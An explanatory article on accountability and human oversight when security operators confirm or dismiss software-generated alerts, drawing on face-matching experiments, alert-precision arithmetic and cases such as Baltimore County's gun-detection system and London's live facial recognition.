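# Accountability and human oversight when operators mainly validate machine-generated security alerts

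## What it means to validate security alerts

Validating a security alert means deciding whether anyone should act on a warning that software has produced. Schools, railways, airports, police forces and companies run software that searches video, sound, images or network records for signs of danger. When the software detects a possible sign, it sends an alert to a person, called the operator, who confirms or dismisses it. Confirming an alert can lead to armed police being sent to a school, while usually nothing further happens after a dismissal.

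The operator who validates an alert did not choose what counts as suspicious, may have only seconds to look, and sometimes works for a different organisation from the one that acts on the alert. Yet organisations that use software to generate alerts tend to cite the operator as the safeguard against its mistakes. The value of that safeguard depends on how many errors operators can catch and who is accountable for the ones they miss.

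### From watching screens to answering alerts

In older camera control rooms, operators watched a bank of screens, noticed events themselves and called for help. People are poor at this, and *Enhancing camera surveillance using computer vision* (Idrees, Shah and Surette, 2018) describes two ways they miss events. Their attention drifts to conversation or daydreams when little changes on screen for a long time, and they can overlook even a bizarre event while searching hard for something else. In a prison-camera experiment by Tickner and Poulton, recounted in *Looking for trouble*, participants detected 83% of suspicious events with four screens, 84% with nine and 64% with sixteen. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% within 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

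Software now does much of the monitoring. Idrees and colleagues expected this to leave the human with a "supervisory assessment and response decision role", and the security industry now describes its work in similar terms. *Human and Tech Collaboration*, published by ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, says current systems monitor continuously and make "first-pass decisions", and calls the change a redesign of "who decides what".

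An operator who validates alerts receives an image, often with a box around part of it, and answers a narrow question, such as whether an object is a gun. Someone watching a street judges for themselves what looks wrong and can follow a hunch to another camera. Alerts direct the operator's attention to where it might matter, but nothing prompts the operator to look at what the software did not flag.

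Checking alarms is an old job, but the judgement has become harder. Julie Webber of The Monitoring Association, a trade body for alarm-monitoring companies, wrote in 2025 that operators are moving from verifying simple binary signals to interpreting human behaviour on video. Research on automation applies only partly to this work. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) describes a shift from active controllers to passive supervisors of systems that very rarely fail, whereas most of the alerts that many security operators see are wrong. These operators can accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias), or ignore or delay action on alerts after many false ones (the cry-wolf effect).

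### The alert chain

A vendor builds the detector, the software that analyses the data, and the deployer is the organisation that chooses to use it. The detector gives each face, object or event a score and raises an alert when the score exceeds a set level, the threshold. The operator confirms or dismisses the alert. A responder, who may be a police officer, a guard or a technician, then acts on confirmed alerts.

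Operators may work for the vendor or for the organisation that uses the system. ZeroEyes, which sells gun detection for existing security cameras, employs its own. Its staff look at each detection and, if they judge the weapon real, send the image, time and camera location to an emergency call centre, on-site security or the police. The company says this takes three to five seconds at its fastest. In Baltimore County, Maryland, Omnilert supplies the system and the schools employ the operators. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the system draws on more than 7,000 cameras, and the district's safety staff "validate or cancel" each alert before notifying the county police. When London's police match faces in the street, they both validate the alerts and respond to them. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use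 of Live Facial Recognition* states that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts.

Alerts can also go to people other than the reviewers, and then a dismissal stops an alert only if every recipient learns of the dismissal and accepts it. In Baltimore County, other administrators receive the same alerts "for awareness purposes". On 20 October 2025, reviewers cancelled an alert from Kenwood High School within about two minutes. Eleven minutes later, the principal reported it anyway to the school's police officer. The officer called the local precinct, and police arrived at 7:23 p.m.

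### Where operators validate alerts

Video analytics is the broadest setting. Software labels objects and actions in camera footage, such as a person in a closed area or an unattended bag. France has tried this kind of software at public events. Ambiguous actions are hard to label. Idrees and colleagues observed that a person can quickly tell an assault from a vigorous hug, while a program needs training examples, and few exist for serious crimes. Gun detection is a narrow form of the same technique. It works only on visible weapons, so the ZeroEyes system doesn't raise an alert for a concealed or holstered pistol.

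Face matching can be live or retrospective. Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* (2026) describes the live form, in which software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and officers review the alerts. In the retrospective form, an investigator submits an image from a crime and the software searches custody photographs for similar faces. British police run more than 25,000 retrospective searches a month, according to the New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). Officers receive live alerts without requesting them, unlike retrospective results, but in both cases someone must decide whether two pictures show the same person.

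Gunshot detection uses microphones spread across a neighbourhood. Software classifies loud bangs and estimates where they came from, and a reviewer may listen to the recording before police set out. In baggage and passenger screening, scanners mark an area of a bag or body that may hide a prohibited item, and a screener clears the mark or orders a search.

Cybersecurity operations centres handle the largest volumes of alerts. Their detectors search network traffic and computer activity for signs of intrusion, and analysts (the operators here) sort the results. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe staff working in tiers: the first makes an initial judgement, the second investigates, and the third hunts for threats that raised no clear alarm. Increasingly, a second layer of software suppresses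 or ranks alerts before the first tier sees them. Some alerts get no decision, and Ndichu and colleagues propose counting these separately as an "uninvestigated rate". *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) envisages analysts validating the software's output at low levels of automation and moving to supervising policy and compliance as automation increases.

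### When the alert concerns a person

A false alarm is an alert about an event that did not happen. Ndichu and colleagues write that in a cybersecurity centre, a false alarm that gets through a filter "merely consumes analyst time". It does more harm than that if it leads a technician to cut off a working machine, but most of that harm falls on the organisation that chose the detector, which can usually reconnect the machine.

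When an alert about a person is wrong, the harm falls on someone who had no say in the system. *Facial recognition in policing*, published in 2026 by the UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists wrongful intervention, accusation and arrest among the consequences of a false match. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, at home in Southampton because software had matched him to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. He told the New Statesman that he had never visited the city. The South West Londoner reported that officers in London held Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, for 30 minutes after a live face match and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents.

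Mistakes about people may also affect some groups more than others. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported in 2025 that eight of ten false alarms from the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance statistically insignificant. Ten cases are too few to show whether the system's errors affect some groups more than others.

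Alerts about objects are harder to separate from alerts about people than vendors and deployers suggest. Some cybersecurity tools score the behaviour of individual employees. Baltimore County Public Schools stress that their gun alerts concern "objects, not individuals", but by the time one of these alerts reached the officers who drove to Kenwood High School, it had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

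### Four outcomes and a formula

A detector either raises an alert or stays silent, whether or not a real event is present. That gives four outcomes: a correct alert, a false alarm, a missed event (a real event that raised no alert) and a correct silence. A correct alert means only that the detector found what it was set to find, not that anyone has reason to act on it. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists eleven alerts at a deployment in Harrow on 6 January 2026. All eleven correctly identified people on the watchlist, but six ended in no action.

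The share of alerts that are correct is the detector's precision. Three quantities determine it:

precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of situations with a real event, s is the detection rate (the share of real events that raise an alert), and f is the false alarm rate (the share of harmless situations that raise one). The numerator represents correct alerts, and the denominator represents all alerts.

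A hypothetical detector processes 1,000,000 video clips, of which 10 show a real threat. It has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

| | Real threat (10 clips) | No threat (999,990 clips) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 correct alerts | about 1,000 false alarms |
| No alert | 1 missed event | about 998,990 correct silences |

The software sorted 99.9% of the clips correctly, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that. But only 9 of its roughly 1,009 alerts were correct, a precision of 0.9%. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000 harmless clips.

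People who hear "0.1%" rarely expect this result because they overlook how rare the real events are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied the concept to intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate needs to be.

If an operator then confirms 90% of the correct alerts and 1% of the false ones, an average of 8.1 real threats and 10 false alarms reach the responder, and precision rises to about 45%. If a second operator also confirms 90% of the correct alerts but lets through half of the false ones, the responder receives an average of 8.1 real threats and 500 false alarms. Precision is then about 1.6%, hardly better than with no check. The operators differ in the ratio of the share of correct alerts they confirm to the share of false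 ones, which is 90 for the first and 1.8 for the second. The first operator's ratio is hard to achieve because the detector has already picked out the harmless clips that most resemble a threat.

Neither operator can recover the threat that raised no alert, and each also dismisses about one in ten of the real threats that did raise one. The detector and operator together therefore miss nearly two of the ten threats, while the detector alone missed one.

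Raising a detector's alert threshold cuts false alarms but misses more real events. Designers know this, and they can keep detectors permissive partly because operators check the alerts. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), on software that detects attackers who misuse a computer's built-in tools, reports far more false alarms than the software's designers expected. It still recommends tolerating them and having analysts sift the results, because the alternative is to miss real attacks. ZeroEyes also puts detection ahead of reducing false alarms, reasoning that its analysts filter them out.

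Measured precision varies widely. A study cited by Ndichu and colleagues found that only about 0.01% of daily alerts at one large cybersecurity centre could be linked to true attacks, far below the precision of the hypothetical detector. Precision can be much higher in live face matching in London. At Ilford on 6 January 2026, the Metropolitan Police recorded twelve alerts, all true, from an estimated 18,285 faces. The force's false alarm rate over more than three million faces was 0.0003%, according to BBC News. That figure is a share of faces scanned, so it doesn't by itself show how often an alert is wrong. The South West Londoner reported a rate of 0.56% for 2025, down from 87.5% in 2020, which makes sense only as a share of alerts.

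The difference between those two denominators matters when few wanted people walk past. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, relays a report in the newspaper Metro that a British Transport Police pilot scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones. Per face, that is about the same false alarm rate as the Metropolitan Police's, but precision was zero. One alert is too little to judge a system by, and the count doesn't show whether the software missed people on the watchlist or none of them came through the stations. The Metropolitan Police's deployment table has the same limitation, with columns for true and false alerts but none for missed events.

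### Accountability, and why an operator complicates it

Accountability here means a duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. This definition follows Bovens's 2007 article on European governance, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist. The actor informs the forum about its conduct, and the forum asks questions and passes judgement. The definition includes consequences because an explanation commits the actor to nothing if none can follow. Bovens uses "consequences" rather than "sanctions" to include bodies such as ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but do obtain redress. Publishing information is not enough. A police force that posts a table of its alerts is being open, but it is accountable only if someone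 can ask about a particular alert and the answer may have consequences.

Software cannot fill the actor's role. Kun (2025) writes in *Can AI be Accountable?* that in too many cases people cannot question an AI system or enter into a discussion with it, let alone sanction it. The operator seems the natural substitute, as someone who made a decision at a known time, can describe what the image showed, and has an employer who can retrain or dismiss them. If alerts went straight from detector to responder, there would be no such person, which is a real argument for keeping the operator.

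But the operator can explain only part of what happened. They know that the shape looked like a rifle, but usually not why the detector flagged it or why the threshold was set where it was. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) concludes that when a public body must answer for a system but its developer need not, answerability exists formally but not in substance. Responsibility is also divided among several parties. *Follow the Norm* (2026) lists the "problem of many hands" among the barriers to accountability for AI, because when many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any one of them to account. After a wrongful stop, the vendor may correctly say that a human made the final decision, the operator that the software had flagged a plausible image, and the officers that they were acting on a confirmed report.

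These numbers also make it hard to judge an operator from individual cases. The careful operator in the example still passes on ten false alarms for every eight real threats, so a wrong confirmation does not prove carelessness. The careless operator confirms just as many real threats, so a court or complaints body that examined only those cases would find nothing wrong. The difference between the two operators shows only across hundreds of false alarms, most of which no such body will ever see. When a threat raises no alert, there is no operator's decision to examine, and any explanation has to come from the people who built the detector and chose its settings.

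## How well operators check alerts

Automation bias leads operators to confirm false alerts, and the cry-wolf effect leads them to dismiss or put off real ones. Operators who avoid both still make mistakes, because many alerts are hard to judge. In face-matching experiments since 2020, untrained people mistook between one in twelve and one in four pairs of similar-looking strangers for the same person. They also rejected about a third of genuine matches.

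### When each failure is likely

How carefully operators check alerts depends largely on the detector's precision. When nearly every alert is right, operators learn from experience that checking seldom changes the outcome, and they may accept the rare false alert. This automation bias is a risk in live face matching in London, where all twelve alerts at one deployment were true. Operators who see mostly false alerts may instead dismiss the rare real one, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. It is a risk at a cybersecurity centre where about one alert in 10,000 relates to a real attack.

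*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a hypothetical technician who watches a submarine's cybersecurity display along with other duties. Signs of a real break-in appear in the same list as notices about outdated printer software, and some alerts never clear because their cause came with the system. The technician learns which types are almost always harmless and closes them unread. Conklin and colleagues call this inference rational given the history, but catastrophic when the rare true alert arrives. They cite studies that found the same pattern in hospitals, where 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid and staff exposed to many such alarms responded more slowly to real events.

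According to research that Conklin and colleagues review, people check reliable software less, a sign of automation bias, when they have several tasks to attend to or when the software's reliability stays constant rather than varying.

Operators can distrust their software and still rely on it too much. Ndichu and colleagues describe how cybersecurity analysts cope with long runs of mostly false alerts: they write blanket rules that suppress whole categories, skim by severity, and rely too heavily on the severity scores that their tools assign. These analysts neglect most alerts because they distrust the software, but they use its severity scores to decide which ones to neglect.

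The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks and gave them problems in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether an offender would reoffend. Three others tested experts on tasks from their own work and found much weaker evidence of the bias. The four studies that found no bias also tested experts on familiar tasks. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to review the advice properly. Security operators do have a reason, so laboratory results may overstate how readily they defer. The comparison is loose, though, because the studies differed in much besides motivation, and motivation does not help people who lack the ability a task requires, such as telling two faces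 apart.

### Discrimination and willingness to confirm

Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure separately how well an operator can tell threats from harmless events and how readily the operator says "threat". The theory assumes that each alert leaves the operator with an impression of some strength. Real threats leave stronger impressions on average than harmless events, but the two ranges overlap. The operator confirms any alert whose impression exceeds a personal cut-off.

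Let H be the share of real threats that the operator confirms and F the share of false alarms that the operator confirms. Two measures follow:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. The first measure, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups of impressions, and a d′ of zero means the operator is guessing. The second, c, is the position of the cut-off. A c of zero is neutral, a negative c means the operator confirms readily, and a positive c means they confirm reluctantly.

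Three operators can have the same d′ and send very different numbers of alerts to the police. The table applies their rates to the hypothetical detector described earlier, which produced 9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones.

| Operator | H | F | d′ | c | Real threats passed on | False alarms passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 0.75 | 0.03 | 2.56 | 0.60 | 6.8 | 30 |
| Neutral | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 | 8.1 | 100 |
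| Ready to confirm | 0.97 | 0.25 | 2.56 | −0.60 | 8.7 | 250 |

All three operators are equally good at telling real threats from false alarms. Compared with the neutral operator, the one who confirms readily passes on 150 more false alarms and, on average, fewer than one additional real threat. The right value of c therefore depends on the harm from a wrongful stop and the harm from a missed attack.

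Automation bias lowers an operator's decision criterion (c) when the software has suggested a threat, and the cry-wolf effect raises it. Neither has to change the operator's ability to tell threats from non-threats (d′), but a blurred image or too little time can reduce it. A remedy that only moves c reduces either misses or false alarms while increasing the other.

### What a machine's verdict does to judgement

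In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland twelve pairs of faces on paper, chosen to be difficult, and asked how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and read that it came from a computer or from another human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched. After excluding people who failed a simple check with celebrity faces, the researchers analysed 343 sets of answers.

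| Label shown | Same-person pairs accepted (H) | Different-person pairs accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The differences in d′ were within the margin of error, but the difference in c between the two labels was not. Volunteers who read "same person" distinguished the faces about as well as the others but required less similarity to say yes. Fysh and Bindemann had found a similar influence in an earlier experiment and thought that labels drew attention away from the faces. Howard and colleagues' result counts against that explanation, since distraction should have lowered d′. It also casts doubt on telling operators to look more carefully as a remedy, because these volunteers were apparently looking carefully enough and still moved their cut-off.

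Labels attributed to a computer and to other people swayed the volunteers equally, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications (18%) than a computer's (8%). The effect was moderate, a gap of eight percentage points in false acceptances, so the volunteers did not simply follow the labels. Someone who validates alerts, however, always works with the equivalent of a "same person" label, because the software sends only what it classifies as a match.

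People rely on the software most when they are unsure, whether or not it is right. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 Americans judge 78 pairs of faces, first alone and then after seeing a simulated system's answer. They told participants, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time. When people had only guessed at first, they switched to the system's answer on 30% of the trials where it was right and 33% of those where it was wrong. When they had felt certain, they switched on 6.7% of trials in both cases.

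Anything that makes face images harder to judge should strengthen the algorithm's influence on operators. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people's judgements followed the algorithm more closely when surgical masks covered part of the faces. Security cameras seldom produce passport-quality portraits, so many operators probably work with images that are hard to judge.

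In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, seeing the software's verdict raised participants' overall accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. They would have reached 92.3% by copying the system every time, but they accepted some of its errors and overruled many of its correct answers. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) tested people using a system that made no errors on the study's 160 pairs of faces. Participants were told that its accuracy on similar tests was above 99.9%, yet none of them scored 100%.

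Given these figures, a deployer might ask why people should check at all. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* accepts that humans are currently "the weaker link" in face matching, but defends their involvement because accurate algorithms still make elementary mistakes, such as matching two people of different sexes, and because errors can fall unevenly across racial groups. Average accuracy is also an incomplete test of human checking, which is meant to catch the software's errors. But participants in the experiment by Hua and colleagues also did badly when the system was wrong, and were right less often after seeing its verdict than before.

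### The errors that reach the operator

Operators rarely get easy false alarms to judge, since the detector has already rejected the cases that look least like a threat.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, measured how often people make mistakes when checking face recognition results, using real Australian passport photographs. For each applicant, commercial software searched more than a million images and returned a list of the eight most similar faces. Participants decided whether the applicant was in the list and, if so, picked the matching face. The applicant appeared in half of the lists. In the main comparison, participants had 18 seconds for each list.

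| Group | Number of people | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Staff who used this software daily did no better than people who had never seen it, and their accuracy was unrelated to their years of employment. Individual passport officers ranged from 20% to 85% correct. The task is harder than a yes-or-no decision because there are eight wrong answers and only one correct one, and the photographs were often taken many years apart. But error rates were also high on lists that did not contain the applicant, where ageing could not explain the errors. White and colleagues suggest that searching a huge database finds strangers who look more alike than any a human researcher could assemble.

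Face recognition software has improved greatly since 2015, but this has not made the operator's job easier. For *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained reviewers false matches from four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy. Each reviewer judged twelve pairs from one algorithm without seeing any verdict. The false matches came from three bands of similarity score, ranging from pairs that would pass only a loose threshold to pairs that would pass a strict one.

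Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the lowest band and 21% in the highest. Their ability to tell matches from non-matches (d′) fell from 1.81 to 1.24, and their bias towards answering "different people" (c) fell from 0.46 to 0.18. The error rate on false matches more than doubled, while the share that reviewers caught fell from about 92% to 79%. These figures contradict the paper's discussion, which states that detection dropped by more than half.

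A stricter threshold still reduces the number of people whom police wrongly stop. Suppose that software compares a million pairs of strangers. At a loose threshold it wrongly matches 1,000 of them, and at the rates measured here reviewers would catch over 90% of these errors and miss nearly 90. At a threshold a hundred times stricter it wrongly matches 10, and reviewers would catch only about 80% and miss about two. A deployer who tightens the threshold and assumes that its operators still catch the same share of errors will overestimate how many they catch.

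The reviewers recognised only 67% of the pairs that did show the same person. If a system is highly precise, with 99 of 100 alerts correct, reviewers with these rates would dismiss about 33 correct alerts and have about a four in five chance of stopping the one false alarm. The design may have exaggerated their reluctance to declare a match, because nine of every twelve pairs showed different people and reviewers may have come to expect that answer. Other features of the study made the task easier, since all the images were sharp, evenly lit portraits and nobody saw a label that might sway them.

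The four algorithms also differed in how easily reviewers could recognise their mistakes. Among the false matches that passed the strictest threshold, reviewers' d′ ranged from 1.06 to 1.44 depending on the algorithm, and the share they wrongly accepted varied nearly twofold. A buyer who compares products on accuracy alone would not see this difference. Edakoth and colleagues propose that organisations relying on human review test how well people catch a product's errors before choosing it.

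### Rare targets and little time

People are more likely to miss something when it seldom appears. Mueller and colleagues describe an experiment in which Papesh and Goldinger asked participants to spot mismatched pairs of photographs, which showed two different people. Participants missed 25% of the mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when only 10% were. Other researchers have found the effect among professionals as well.

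As measured by c, people drift towards whichever answer is usually right. At a passport desk, almost everyone is who they claim to be, so the officer drifts towards "match" and lets the impostor through. In a queue made up almost entirely of false alarms, the same drift would lead an operator to dismiss the real threat. The rare cases are also rarer in real work than in the laboratory. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one in 400 passport applications is fraudulent, and in the hypothetical gun-detection queue about one alert in 112 is real.

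The software can speed up this drift. Mueller and colleagues told Londoners that about 10% of the pairs would be mismatches and had them judge each pair alone, then again with the system's help. One group of 54 saw a similarity score between 0 and 1, with a cut-off of 0.5. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups had nearly the same d′, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match". This inclination grew quickly during the early trials and showed in the judgements they made before seeing the verdict on a pair, because a long run of "match" verdicts had taught them to expect a match.

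In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, participants changed their answer after the system's verdict more often when they had less time to see the faces, which stayed on screen for two, five or ten seconds. They changed it on 17.7% of trials at two seconds and 14.8% at ten. The verdict also helped them more at two seconds, because they had done worse on their own. Without a time limit, the average person takes five to six seconds to compare two unfamiliar faces, according to studies that Hua and colleagues review. ZeroEyes gives three to five seconds as its analysts' fastest time from detection to dispatch, though deciding whether an object is a gun is a different task.

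It is less clear whether time pressure makes people accept more of the software's errors. When the system was wrong, its verdict reduced participants' accuracy by 44% at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten, in relative terms. The smaller reduction at ten seconds is consistent with such an effect, but the system made only two errors at each speed and the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier version of the experiment with easier faces found no significant effects of the kind the researchers expected. They cite luggage-screening studies with a similar pattern, in which time pressure made unaided screeners perform worse but not those with an automated aid, and the aided screeners still performed worse than the aid alone.

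*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites experiments in which people became considerably worse at noticing mismatches over a single prolonged session. An operator may therefore validate the same image less accurately at the end of a full shift than at the start.

### From the laboratory to the control room

Cybersecurity centres should be the best place to test these findings because they record nearly everything. Ndichu and colleagues define a measure of how far an analyst's accuracy drops between the start of a shift and any later moment. As evidence of such a drop, they cite a 2022 study by Alahmadi and colleagues, in which analysts reported feeling that their decisions got worse under a steady load of false positives. This evidence is weaker than a direct measurement because it relies on the analysts' own assessment of their decisions.

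Alahmadi's work, as Conklin and colleagues summarise it, also shows that analysts learn to ignore kinds of alert that harmless local behaviour explains. For example, a detector may correctly flag an unusual login, but the analyst knows that a colleague always logs in that way. Better detection alone will not remove alerts of this kind. Conklin and colleagues quote an average of 4,484 alerts a day per team, of which 67% receive no action and 83% are false, but these figures deserve caution because they come from Vectra AI, a company that sells threat-detection software.

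Newer studies mostly evaluate software on prepared data sets. Of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed, only a few involved trials in working centres. In one exception, a 2025 study, Singh and colleagues followed analysts in a live centre as they worked with a large language model. The analysts used it to gather context and interpret what they saw, but rarely to reach a final decision. Singh and colleagues recommend that such tools present evidence without a recommendation. That would fit the results of the labelling experiments, but the study describes how analysts behave and does not establish that they judge better when the tool gives only evidence.

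Some of the laboratory findings should hold in a control room. The difficulty of matching unfamiliar faces certainly does, because passport officers have shown it with their own materials. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs. Volunteers' tendency to follow a machine's verdict has appeared in several groups and experimental designs, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain. Its size in a working control room is uncertain because most participants were members of the public with little at stake.

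Laboratory tasks also remove information that real operators may have. A guard can switch to another camera, see that the "rifle" is a cleaner's broom when the person turns, or know the employee in the picture. Howard and colleagues cite such outside information as a reason to keep a human involved. A control room that sends its operators a single cropped image makes their task more like the laboratory's and loses much of that advantage. The percentages from face matching do not apply to guns on video or bangs in an audio recording, because those tasks involve no comparable special skill and their false alarms look or sound different.

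### Attempts to improve the check

The largest measured difference in these studies is between people. Facial examiners beat other passport staff by about 20 percentage points, mainly because they picked the wrong face less often. They missed as many matching faces as everyone else. White and colleagues tested only seven examiners and could not say whether training, feedback or natural ability explained the gap. Because accuracy varied widely and was unrelated to experience, they recommend testing staff on realistic examples and choosing those who do well. This would raise d′, which changing the instructions cannot be expected to do. Such testing requires alerts with known answers, which a later section covers.

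Operators who commit to an answer before seeing the machine's verdict cannot copy it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of this idea in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, with participants in Germany and a system that was right on 92.5% of face pairs. In one experiment, 80 people could ask for the system's verdict, and did so on 26.5% of trials. Their overall accuracy was no better than when the verdict appeared automatically, because they tended to follow the verdict when they asked for it, even if it was wrong, and lost its help when they didn't ask.

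In another experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the system's verdict only if it contradicted them. When contradicted, they changed their answers in 44% of cases. They scored 93.2%, slightly above the system alone but not significantly different from people who saw the verdict at once. Fewer people accepted a wrong verdict when they were shown one. But when a person and the system independently made the same mistake, the verdict stayed hidden and the error went uncorrected. These shared mistakes were common enough that final answers matched a wrong verdict in 2.8% of cases, compared with 2.1% when the verdict was visible throughout.

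Alert work adds a difficulty that these experiments did not have, because an operator whose queue contains only alerts knows the machine's verdict before opening the image. To judge "blind", operators would need a queue that also contains images the detector did not flag, so they would have to check more images for each alert. Even that might not remove the machine's influence, since the London participants who saw a run of bare verdicts carried their expectations into judgements they made before seeing the next verdict.

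**Showing confidence or reasons.** An operator who knows that a match barely passed the threshold could look at it more sceptically. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, people who saw a similarity score did moderate their confidence in this way, and they leaned less towards "match" than those who saw only a verdict. But they were no better at telling matches from non-matches (d′). Kokje and colleagues found no overall benefit from scores shown automatically or on request. The 77 participants who could request a score mostly did so when they already doubted the verdict, and they were then more likely to reject correct advice. These results are compatible because a score can change how willing operators are to confirm a match, which helps if they were too willing or too reluctant, but they can't learn from it what to look for in a face.

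Fuller explanations have had mixed results. Kokje and colleagues cite studies in which explanations improved decisions, others in which they had no effect, and others in which they led people to accept more wrong advice, apparently because having an explanation increased their trust. In one face-identification study, maps that highlighted the regions behind the algorithm's decision brought no improvement. Explanations may still help a flagged person dispute an alert, but the evidence does not support relying on them to help operators catch more errors.

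EU law requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, and New Zealand supermarkets had two staff check each match in the face-matching trial that the country's Privacy Commissioner examined in 2025. If two people judge independently and both must agree, the chance that an alert is confirmed is the product of their individual rates. With the rates that Edakoth and colleagues measured for the hardest false matches, the share of false alarms confirmed would fall from 21% to about 4%, and the share of correct alerts confirmed from 67% to about 45%. A second checker therefore protects people from wrongful stops, but the pair will miss considerably more true matches unless both are very good.

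The calculation also assumes that the two checkers make unrelated mistakes, but people who look at the same image often make related ones. Dowsett and colleagues, as summarised by Howard and colleagues, had people work in pairs to match faces. Working together helped individuals, but pairs either did no better than their better member or fell short of what two independent judges should achieve. A second checker who can see that a colleague has confirmed the match is in the same position as the volunteers who read "same person" and believed that a human had written it, and those volunteers moved their cut-off as far as the ones who trusted a computer. The second checker should therefore see the image without the first checker's answer.

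An algorithm can provide an independent judgment. Phillips and colleagues combined one facial examiner's similarity ratings with an algorithm's, made independently, and the combination made no errors on their test. Kokje and colleagues and Hua and colleagues both cite this kind of result as better than anything people achieve by reacting to an algorithm's decision. However, the operator would then supply a rating to a formula instead of validating alerts and would no longer make the final decision, and so could not answer for it in the way deployers now claim.

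If overload leads operators to ignore alerts, sending them fewer should help, but it is hard to choose which to withhold. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* suggests sending people only the cases where the software is uncertain. Its algorithm did make more errors near the match cut-off, which supports the idea. However, the paper also argues that humans are needed to catch elementary mistakes. Those may also occur away from the cut-off, and operators who never received confident matches could not catch the mistakes among them.

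Conklin and colleagues propose a system that estimates how busy a submarine's crew is from data such as depth and the number of nearby vessels, and holds back low-value alerts when the workload is high. Their central hypothesis, that such data can predict when people will review badly, has yet to be tested. They also recognise that a crew which sees only pre-selected alerts may start to approve them automatically. By raising precision, the filter would replace the cry-wolf effect with automation bias. As precautions, they suggest recording every alert the software handles by itself and regularly requiring people to review a sample of those alerts, but these measures are also untested.

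## What happens after the check, and who answers for errors

An operator can correctly dismiss an alert and still fail to protect the person it concerns, as happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland.

### How an alert and its cancellation travel

A deployer can hold an alert back until an operator has confirmed it, so that a dismissed alert reaches nobody else. ZeroEyes's gun detection service works roughly this way. Alternatively, the deployer can send the alert to many people while the operators are still deciding. If the gun is real, the early alert could give a principal an extra minute or two to lock the doors. If it isn't, the operators have to send a cancellation, and anyone who passed on the alert has to pass that on too.

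Baltimore County combines the two. *What is Omnilalert?*, a Newsweek article (Matthews, 2026), explains that Omnilert's monitoring staff first review detections that meet a set threshold. They send the ones they approve to the school district in a notification that can include video, enlarged images and the alert's current status. The district's safety staff then make the final decision under its protocol. But the district had set the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert approved an alert, according to a legal complaint by four students summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. If so, administrators and police learned of a possible gun just as the district's safety staff began their check.

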